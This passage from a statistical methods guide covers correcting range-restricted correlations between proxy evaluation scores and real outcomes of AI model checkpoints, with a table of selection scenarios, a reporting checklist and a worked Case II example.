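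| Good outcomes only | Shrinks, keeps its sign | Case II with proxy and outcome exchanged | Spread of outcomes among all candidates, rarely available |
| Best and worst scorers only | Inflated | Case II | Proxy scores of all candidates |
| Mixed sizes or families | Usually inflated, can reverse | Separate correlations within groups | Size and family of each system |
| Random draw with known chances | None after weighting | Inverse-probability weights | Each candidate's chance of a trial |
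| Training against the proxy | Same score, often a worse outcome | None | New outcomes for the trained systems |

A study may fit several rows at once, and a formula's assumptions can fail together. Gross and Fleischman point out in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that earlier research had tested Case II when either its assumptions about the data or its assumption about selection failed, but not when both did, which is more realistic. When a study fits several rows, outcomes for a few randomly drawn candidates are probably more useful than a more elaborate formula.

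### What to report

Readers can judge a correlation between a proxy and an outcome only if they know which systems it covers. A report should state:

- the decision and the population that the correlation is meant to inform
- the number of candidates, and how many training runs or model families they came from
- the number kept and the number with outcomes, including trials that stopped early
- the selection rule, with any exceptions
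- *u*, and the group of systems that supplied the unrestricted spread
- the raw correlation with its interval
- the corrected correlation with its interval, and the method used
- whether the proxy scores are fresh, and whether anyone trained the systems against the proxy
- whether the outcomes come from real use or a limited trial

Carretta and Ree point out that the ordinary formula for a confidence interval slightly understates the uncertainty of a range-restricted correlation, and the report should mention this.

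A report on the running example can give the main figures in a few lines: "We scored 200 checkpoints and ran live trials of the 20 with the highest scores, without exceptions. The standard deviation of the proxy among these 20 was 0.41 times that among all 200. The correlation with live outcomes was 0.37 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.70), or 0.70 after Case II correction (−0.21 to 0.92)."

Researchers should also publish the scores behind such figures. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only the best-scoring model of each family in its main results table, but it gives the scores of all 45 models in an appendix. Readers can therefore calculate a correlation from all the models instead of a selected set.
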